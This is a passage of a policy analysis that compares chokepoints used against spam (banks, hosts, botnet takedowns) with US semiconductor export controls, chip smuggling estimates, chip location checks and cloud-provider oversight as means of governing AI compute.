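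Defenders can use language models too. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two of them on a collection of real and synthetic emails. The models detected phishing well without special training, but had difficulty separating spam from valid mail. That distinction is partly a matter of opinion, since some people want offers that others consider spam.

AI may matter more for messages aimed at one person. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* used web searches to find information about each person and generated an email to match. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. The generic messages did equally well whether a human or a language model wrote them, so the advantage came from the personal details. Criminals used to spend time finding such details, but the software found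 them at minimal cost.

So far, AI has not led to a visible rise in spam as a share of email. Kaspersky's figure was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023. This is weak evidence of how much spam gets past filters or how convincing it is.

Some spammers get past filters by having a trusted company send the message. Kaspersky describes how fraudsters put a scam in the description of a Google Forms survey and enter the victim's address as the respondent's. Google's servers then send the victim a notification that looks authentic to most spam filters. Others put their text in the name of an organization on OpenAI's platform and invite victims to join. A recipient's mail provider can hardly block Google, but Google can limit what strangers send through its forms.

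### What victims lose

Neither approach has stopped losses from rising. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in reported losses from internet crime, up from $16.6 billion in 2024 and $4.2 billion in 2020. Rao and Reiley's estimate of spam's yearly cost is similar, at $20 billion, but it covers costs such as security and wasted time, while the FBI counts money that victims reported losing.

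| Type of crime | Complaints in 2025 | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |

Phishing accounts for 19% of all complaints but only 1% of losses, although a stolen password may lead to losses that are recorded in another category. Business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates someone the victim does business with, costs far more per case. Together, the two categories account for about 16% of losses. The largest source of losses, cryptocurrency investment fraud, typically starts with contact through a text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, which even a perfect email filter would not stop.

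Complaints that mentioned AI involved $893 million, or about 4% of losses. For business email compromise, the figure was $30 million, or 1%. These are probably underestimates, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

Estimates of the trend in phishing differ by source. APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counted 3.8 million attacks in 2025, barely more than the year before (*Phishing Activity Trends Report*). In November 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that its detections had risen to 1.5 times the previous year's level worldwide and 4.5 times in Europe (Poireault, 2026, *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally*). The two figures cover different periods, and a company's detections can also rise because it has more customers or better software.

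### Chokepoint action also needs detection

Acting on banks or hosting companies still requires someone to recognize spam and find out which businesses are responsible, which is difficult work. Levchenko and colleagues had to trace tens of thousands of domains to affiliate programs before they could use test purchases to identify the banks, and Edwards and colleagues needed a spam trap to measure the effect of takedowns.

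Investigators judge an organization once, while a filter judges every message, so investigators can spend days and hundreds of dollars on each decision. They also need better evidence, because their mistakes do more harm. A user can retrieve a message from the spam folder, but a lawful shop that loses its merchant account may have to close.

Offenders can also hide from this kind of detection, for example by refusing orders from suspected test buyers. Filters can even keep evidence from the people who trace spammers. APWG recorded 45% fewer spam campaigns in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before, and reported that mail systems were preventing users from forwarding phishing messages to it.

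Filters benefit from chokepoints in return, because port 25 blocking and compulsory authentication both make senders easier to observe and judge.

### The cases compared

The following table compares six of the main cases. "Substitute" means whatever would let the offender carry on as before.

| | Domain names (.cn, eNom) | Merchant accounts | McColo | Rustock | Port 25 in Brazil | Bulk-sender rules |
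|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suppliers** | About 900 registrars | Three banks for 95% of spam volume, more later | One host with two network connections | Over 100 servers at many hosts | Brazil's main internet providers | Three large mailbox providers |
| **Substitute** | Under $1, little delay | Usually days or weeks, plus lost holdbacks | New host within days or weeks | Cheap servers, but no contact with infected computers | Mail accounts or computers abroad | None for reaching a given mailbox, but compliance is cheap |
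| **Supplier's motive** | Weak at most registrars | Fines from Visa | Evidence from a newspaper | Court order | Joint action with the regulator | Cleaner inboxes for users |
| **Legal authority** | Registry and registrar rules | Card network contracts | Network companies' own decision | US trademark law | Agreement among providers and regulator | Control of their own servers |
| **Cost of identifying offenders** | Low per name, but endless names | A test purchase per account | Years of tracking | Part of six months' planning | None | Low, mostly automatic |
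| **Harm to lawful users** | Paperwork and higher prices for .cn buyers | Low with test purchases, higher if banks drop risky sellers | Possible damage to police inquiries | Seizure of unrelated data | Exceptions needed for home mail servers | Some lost mail |
| **Duration** | Weeks at most | Months for pirated software, often brief for pharmacies | Weeks or months | Botnet still inactive after four months | Lasting | Continuing since 2024 |

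The number of suppliers involved does not explain why some results lasted and others did not. Spam recovered after the shutdown of McColo, a single company. Rustock used more than 100 servers, but it stayed offline because its infected computers could not find replacement servers.

Continued pressure seems to matter more. A port 25 block and the bulk-sender rules apply every day without a new investigation. The software company's repeated complaints did more damage than the less comprehensive ones about pharmacies. Suppliers also need a reason to keep cooperating, and Visa's fines gave the banks one.

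Cases outside the table partly support this. Britain's advertisements against DDoS attacks worked while they ran but stopped working soon afterward. But persistence is not enough if substitutes are easy to get. The DDoS sites that the authorities seized in 2023 all soon came back, and attacks hardly fell. Replacement may be getting faster, too. *Scams overtake phishing as attacks grow shorter-lived* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes data from the internet company Akamai in which the average phishing campaign lasted 48.3 days in late 2025 and 22 days by the second quarter of 2026. Some sites reappeared within hours of a takedown.

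Six cases cannot establish a general rule, especially when they differ in seven ways. Researchers also chose them because good data existed, and measured success differently in each. The evidence is the botnet's inactivity for Rustock, a country ranking for Brazil, and a fall in unauthenticated mail for the sender rules. None of these shows a lasting fall in total spam. The cases better support a narrower conclusion, that the effect was brief where offenders could get a cheap substitute within days and it worked as well as what they had lost.

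## Semiconductor supply as a chokepoint for AI

A country that loses access to advanced AI chips needs much longer to find a substitute than a spammer who loses a server or a bank. A few companies dominate each of the main production steps, and a newcomer needs years to catch up. Since 2022, the United States has used this dependence on a few suppliers to limit China's compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models.

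### Four steps and their suppliers

An AI chip has two main components. The logic die does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed beside it, supplies the data. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, a contract manufacturer called a foundry makes the logic die, and specialized companies make the memory. The foundry prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern.

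Lithography is the most concentrated step. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes the Dutch company ASML as the only one to have mastered extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines at scale, and the most advanced AI systems depend on them. ASML also has 98.7% of the market for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

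Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026)). That figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is only a rough guide to AI chips. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives revenue shares of 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron in the same quarter. SK hynix had 58% three months earlier, so shares can change quickly, but the same three companies supply nearly all HBM.

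Chip design is less concentrated. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents of compute in 2026. One H100-equivalent is the calculating speed of an H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But Google has a large alternative, and its partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about a third of Nvidia's estimated quarterly average.

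China has companies working on all four steps, and their progress gives a rough idea of how long a replacement takes:

| Step | Leading suppliers | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | DUV at commercial scale around the mid-2030s, EUV in the late 2030s |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC, limited to 5 nm-class chips until at least 2030; TSMC began making them in 2020 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, two generations behind and unlikely to meet demand before 2030 |
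| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | Huawei, three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030 |

RX-Promotion, the pharmacy program that lost its accounts in Iceland, waited 12 weeks for new ones.

### How long lithography takes to copy

The lithography dates matter most, because a foundry without good machines cannot catch up in fabrication. AI Futures Project based them on ASML's history. It judged that China's 2025 EUV prototype was roughly equivalent to machines ASML demonstrated in 2006 or 2008. TSMC began commercial production with ASML's EUV machines 12 to 14 years later, in 2020. The same interval would put China's equivalent between 2037 and 2039. Measuring from the start of each side's research instead gives 2038 to 2044.

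This forecast rests on a single precedent, and China could take less time. Its engineers know which approaches failed, can take apart imported machines and have recruited former ASML employees. AI may also speed up some of the research. But ASML relied on about 5,100 suppliers, some of them already the best in the world, and China's suppliers have much less experience.

Some analysts expect faster progress. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes a report that a state-owned company would build about five such machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year. The mid-2030s forecast is for large-scale commercial use. Five machines would fall short of that, but they suggest that the forecast's earlier dates deserve more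 weight.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The US has tightened its export controls several times and has also relaxed them. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) lists the early steps, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) covers the most recent. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

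| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Aug. 2022 | Limits on software for designing the most advanced chips |
| Oct. 2022 | License requirement for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China; limits on Americans' work for Chinese chip factories |
| Oct. 2023 | Tighter and broader chip controls |
| Dec. 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| Jan. 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
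| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Nvidia says it will resume H20 sales after a government assurance |
| Dec. 2025 | President Trump announces sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| Jan. 2026 | BIS begins to consider H200 licenses case by case |
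| Nov. 2026 | New license requirements for five more countries and for data centers serving Chinese companies |

The largest reversal concerned the H200, which has about six times the performance of the H20, according to Tom's Hardware. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) made license approval depend on security requirements. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a 25% tariff, introduced at about the same time, on advanced AI chips imported for uses outside the American technology supply chain. The government could therefore earn money from chips that passed through the US on their way to China.

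The rule of November 19, 2026, by contrast, requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS saw a risk that buyers there would pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made at foreign foundries, and it covers renting compute to Chinese companies. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

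### Chips that China bought legally

Before the April 2025 restriction, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The H200 decision has made less difference than its critics feared. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026 (*What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips provide less than a fifth of the computing power of the earlier H20 imports.

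American policy is only one reason for low sales. After Washington agreed to allow the H20 again in 2025, Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy it, according to GPS Daily. A chip supplier can lose its leverage over customers if they are willing to go without its chips.

### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 (about a fifth of the total) to 1.6 million (more than half).

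The researchers combined two methods. For the first, they added up chips that had allegedly left legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The result depends mostly on the detection rate, which nobody knows. Suppose investigators know of 150,000 H100-equivalents that reached China. If they detect 10% of smuggled chips, the true total is 1.5 million. At 25% it is 600,000, and at 80% it is under 190,000.

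The second method, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the estimated volume per seller. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. These estimates are broadly similar to Epoch AI's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates both built on CNAS's work.

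Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. According to Grunewald, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in a late 2025 audit, but later said it had located substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed's chips, the list's total would fall from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

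Trade statistics provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Not all servers contain AI chips, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calculates an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server for imports from Indonesia and Malaysia, far more than an ordinary server costs.

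One estimate puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, or about a million chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. That is higher than Epoch AI's median, but it comes from a company's private data and appeared almost a year after the period Epoch AI covered.

### What China makes itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Its main chip is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's.

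Huawei's AI chip production depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of HBM before the US restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese HBM, while half of its chips will use slower memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

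SemiAnalysis took apart a recent Huawei phone processor and found that SMIC's newest process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6. But without EUV machines, SMIC has to print each layer in more steps, which raises costs. American Affairs also reports low and inconsistent yields, meaning many chips on a wafer do not work.

In May 2026, Huawei announced plans to get around this by making 1.4 nm-class chips without EUV machines. Fortune (2026) points out that this would defy the industry's consensus. The method involves stacking logic in layers, and the first AI chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028.

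The shortage is visible in China's data centers. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest, but it has about 7% of the compute of the largest American one, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

### A large gap in chips, a smaller one in models

China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including chips it makes itself, while 72% has gone to the US. Yet Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. Parekh (2026), a commentator, estimates in *AI* that the American lead is three to six months and expects it to grow to nine months. This is only one estimate, and the size of the lead depends on which models and tasks are compared.

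Parekh attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own. Developers can also copy published methods. But time behind the leader can be a misleading measure, because a company with enough chips to train one good model may still lack the capacity to serve millions of users or run thousands of AI agents.

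The controls have therefore had a much clearer effect on China's chip supply than on its best models. It is hard to say how large the gap in models would have been without them.

### Are chips a governable input?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, for four reasons. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they need buildings and a great deal of power. A supplier can refuse to sell chips to a buyer, whereas data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy. Chips can also be counted, and their supply chain is very concentrated.

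Later evidence supports some of these claims better than others. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images, which fits the claim about detection. But smuggling shows that exclusion is incomplete. Smuggled chips are also hard to count, and the high end of Epoch AI's estimate is more than five times the low end.

IFP, a think tank, makes an economic case for excluding Chinese buyers. When demand exceeds what factories can make, every chip sold to China is one that a buyer elsewhere cannot have. The case is weaker when the chips are old and few others want them, or when factories have spare capacity.

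### Do controls speed up substitution?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the most prominent critic of the controls. He argues that they push China to build its own industry, and that selling chips would keep it dependent on American technology. In September 2025, he said Chinese chipmakers were "nanoseconds behind us."

There is some evidence that export controls help Chinese toolmakers. Chinese chip factories used to avoid domestic lithography machines because ASML's were better. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use one. Controls take away that choice, and sales of Chinese tools for other steps, such as etching and cleaning, have already grown as factories lost access to foreign ones. Each factory that adopts a domestic tool gives the toolmaker experience and money to improve it.

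The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese companies to largely replace Nvidia and AMD in China. But if the total supply is small, a 90% share can still leave the country with much less compute than it wants.

China wanted self-reliance even before the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policies already restrict foreign companies' access to the market as domestic companies improve. Beijing's reported ban on buying the H20 fits this pattern and makes it doubtful that chip sales would create lasting dependence on U.S. suppliers.

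Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* offers a way to test how much substitution matters. It compares two American policies and estimates how many times more compute the US would have than Chinese companies in 2030:

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated access to American compute | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement of controls | 17 times | 5 times |

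If the critics are entirely right, Chinese production would grow slowly under regulated access and fast under strict enforcement. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would give the US a larger lead before then, peaking at 12 times in 2027 instead of 7. After 2030, though, it would leave China with a stronger industry of its own and the US with less to withhold.

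The value of controls therefore depends partly on when a lead matters most. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others argue that AI may soon build its own successors, which would make the next few years decisive. Huang expects more gradual progress, in which case a temporary lead would be worth less.

### Denying chips and counting them

Governments can also use the supply chain to learn where chips are without withholding them. If the US and China agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, for example, each would want to know how much compute the other had.

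Denying chips to a rival affects only that rival, and each chip that gets through reduces the effect. An agreement based on counting chips would instead have to cover both countries' chips, most of which are in the US. It could tolerate some errors, as long as the uncounted chips were too few to train a forbidden model.

Current knowledge probably falls short of that standard. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates, but the range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million. Refusing sales makes the problem worse because it gives buyers a reason to use shell companies. If China could legally buy any chip that it registered, it would have less reason to hide chips, but it would also have more of them.

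Some people want both a slowdown in US AI development and tighter controls. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic argues that the US can safely slow down only if China does too, and that tighter controls would slow China down.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and update the entry whenever the chip changed hands. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US needs at least a "know your customer" system, in which sellers check who their buyers are, to enforce its existing rules.

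The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. It would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within 2 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip can be at most 200 kilometers away, since the signal travels both ways, which rules out China. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make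 it seem closer without copying the key.

A late or missing answer is harder to interpret, because the network may be slow or the owner may have switched the chip off. If 1% of a million registered chips were offline for ordinary reasons, inspectors would have 10,000 false alarms to check. The method also doesn't cover chips sold without it or made in China.

In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built software that could help customers track their chips' location, but its use is voluntary. Manual checks can be difficult, as the Megaspeed audit shows. Grunewald notes that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having the company's servers.

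Chinese regulators have objected to such checks. In July 2025, they summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and cited American calls for tracking. A system for verifying an agreement would have to convince both sides that it reveals only what they agreed to share and that nobody can use it to shut the chips down.

### A state is not a pharmacy

Some spammers gave up when their costs exceeded their revenue, but China's government can keep funding chips at a loss because it considers them strategically important. The latest round of its main semiconductor fund is worth $48 billion. Raising China's costs may slow its chip development but is unlikely to stop it.

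Smugglers are much more like spammers. Epoch AI suggests that restricted chips may resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. A smuggler who buys servers for $400,000 each and sells them for $600,000 breaks even when one shipment in three is seized. At a sale price of $800,000, the smuggler breaks even when half are seized. Authorities often discover a scheme only after many deliveries, so smugglers probably lose a smaller share of shipments than this, although they also risk prison.

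Legal suppliers can react to pressure much as banks did to Visa's fines. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects, according to Nanos and colleagues. As with risky merchants, some customers who lost supplies were probably lawful.

### Chips keep working after delivery

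A pharmacy needs its merchant account for every sale, so its card revenue stops the day the account closes. But an AI chip works for years after delivery, so controls can stop a country from adding compute without removing what it already has.

Cutting off a country's chip supply reduces its computing power gradually, because the chips it already has keep working. A country that buys 100,000 equally powerful chips a year, each lasting five years, has 500,000 in use. A year after a complete cutoff, it still has 400,000. Lithography machines also remain in use after a cutoff. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and SMIC is using such machines to make Huawei's chips.

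Old chips lose value as competitors buy better ones. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If two countries start with equal compute and one grows at that rate while the other stays the same, the second has 40% as much as the first after one year and 16% after two. Chip controls therefore work slowly and need to last for years.

Buyers can also prepare if they see restrictions coming. China's stockpile of HBM kept Huawei's production going for more than a year after the December 2024 controls. Spammers did the same on a smaller scale, using cheap .cn domains for about six weeks after the registry changed its rules.

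### The controlling country is a competitor

The US is China's main competitor in AI, so even if it restricts chip exports for security reasons, China can reasonably suspect a commercial motive and has less reason to accept the restrictions as legitimate. Visa, by contrast, did not sell pills, so it gained no market share when it threatened banks that served illegal pharmacies.

Competition also puts conflicting pressures on American policy, because AI developers benefit if Chinese rivals lack chips, but chipmakers lose a large market. The United States restricted exports of the H20 to China and then allowed them again within four months. Visa's complaints worked best when banks could expect another one after each new account. Chinese buyers and American exporters, by contrast, can hope that the next administration or summit will change the rule.

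American controls also depend on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The US pushed the Netherlands to block an EUV sale to China in 2019, but ASML can still sell China some immersion DUV machines. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, is intended to stop these sales. Allied governments bear part of the burden of such restrictions, while American AI companies receive much of the benefit.

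### Retaliation

A pharmacy program that lost its bank could do little to hurt Visa, but China controls a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. China mines most of the world's supply and refines an even larger share. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the US, it began requiring export licenses for seven of the metals, and some foreign carmakers soon had to pause production.

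In October 2025, China announced much broader controls that would also have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. After Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met later that month, China suspended these controls for a year. China had used its control of rare earths to loosen US export restrictions, as the US in turn suspended a rule that had extended them to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

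Concern about retaliation has continued to influence policy. American officials were preparing for a response when they issued the November 2026 rule in the same week as Trump's visit to China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course is most likely, partly because fear of retaliation will keep the US from committing fully to strict enforcement.

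## Cloud providers as a chokepoint for AI

Many AI developers rent their compute from cloud providers, which could enforce rules on them much as acquiring banks enforced Visa's rules on pharmacies. A provider can end a customer's access at any time, whereas a government cannot use export controls to take back a chip that a buyer already owns.

### Who owns AI compute and who rents it

A developer that rents compute reserves chips for anywhere from hours to years and connects to them over the internet. The provider supplies the building, power, chips and network, and the developer runs its own software on the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent because data centers with tens of thousands of AI chips are expensive to build and large operators have lower costs.

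Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 67% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* puts their shares for the last quarter of 2025 at 28%, 21% and 14%, a total of 63%. The two totals do not seem to be on the same basis, so the difference does not show that the companies' combined share grew.

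Cloud spending also covers websites, storage and other ordinary computing, so ownership of AI chips is a better measure for AI. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies rent out only part of that compute. Google, for example, divides its chips among its own AI models, its other products and its cloud customers.

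OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. If either company's main suppliers cut it off, it would have to find a very large number of chips elsewhere, and few other providers have that many.

Smaller customers have more choice. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers, including those inside Google and Meta, together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. New providers can also grow quickly. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue rose from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years. A new cloud company can buy the same chips as its competitors, whereas a new lithography company would have to develop a machine that only ASML can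 make. Cloud computing is therefore a weaker chokepoint than the chips it runs on.

### What a provider can see

Providers need some information about their customers to send them bills and keep the machines running:

| What the provider knows | Why it knows | What it may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's name and payment details | It signs a contract and sends bills | Who owns the customer, or who uses the chips through it |
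| The number and type of chips | It assigns them | What the customer rents elsewhere |
| How long and how hard the chips run | It charges for time and monitors the hardware | What they are calculating |
| How much data moves between chips and to the internet | It runs the network | What the data contain, especially if the customer encrypts them |

The provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done from the number of chips, their speed and the time they run. It can also get some idea of the type of work from the pattern of use. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy data traffic between them. When a finished model answers users' questions, the load tends to rise and fall with the time of day.

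Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use such data to recognize large training runs without reading anything confidential. But providers cannot verify what data a customer trains on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. To a provider without that access, training a model to design medicines might look much the same as training one to find software flaws.

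A customer could also disguise a training run, for example by splitting it across accounts or adding pointless calculations. Heim and colleagues list resisting such evasion as an unsolved problem. They hope that "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden even from the provider while the chips process it, could eventually let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest.

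### Record-keeping, verification and enforcement

Heim and colleagues propose that providers help governments oversee the most advanced AI systems. Besides protecting models from theft, providers would do three things:

1. **Keep records.** The provider stores the customer's identity and how much compute it has used. After an incident, investigators could trace a model to the company that trained it.
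2. **Verify.** The provider checks who the customer is and whether its usage fits what it has told the government. A company that reported a small training run but used 30,000 chips for three months would have to explain the difference.
3. **Enforce.** The provider limits or ends access if a customer breaks the rules, such as by training a model without a required license.

Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding. Banks have comparable duties under rules against money laundering.

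The scheme is meant to apply only to customers with very large workloads, which limits the loss of privacy and the cost of compliance. Heim and colleagues warn that it needs support from many countries, because developers could otherwise move to places with looser rules. A provider that reports to one government may lose foreign customers, particularly other governments.

### Attempts to make cloud providers check their customers

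American law has covered chips much more clearly than remote access to them. In 2009, the Commerce Department advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the internet, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one abroad.

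In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a model that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal.

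That same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, covered chips and, for the first time, the weights of some advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). It also changed a program that let approved foreign data centers import chips more easily. BIS later decided not to enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights.

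Congress has tried to give BIS clear authority over the rental of AI chips. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote use of controlled chips, but BIS would still have to decide which chips and customers to cover. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024 (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

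The Senate had not passed the new version by mid-November 2026, and its sponsors will have to start again if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Providers would often have a financial reason not to report, because the suspect is a paying customer.

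### The November 2026 rule

Without waiting for Congress, BIS used its existing authority over chip exports to make some exports depend on who will use the chips remotely. Under its rule of November 19, 2026, a seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

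The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it calculates with. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. It adds that the rule covers indirect access, such as through a reseller that trains models for a Chinese company. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, but not those that generate text, images or code.

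Morrison Foerster explains that data centers count as one if they are linked to share work. Those that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they risk restrictions on future chip supplies. The firm also thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

Because the rule regulates exports, it does not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

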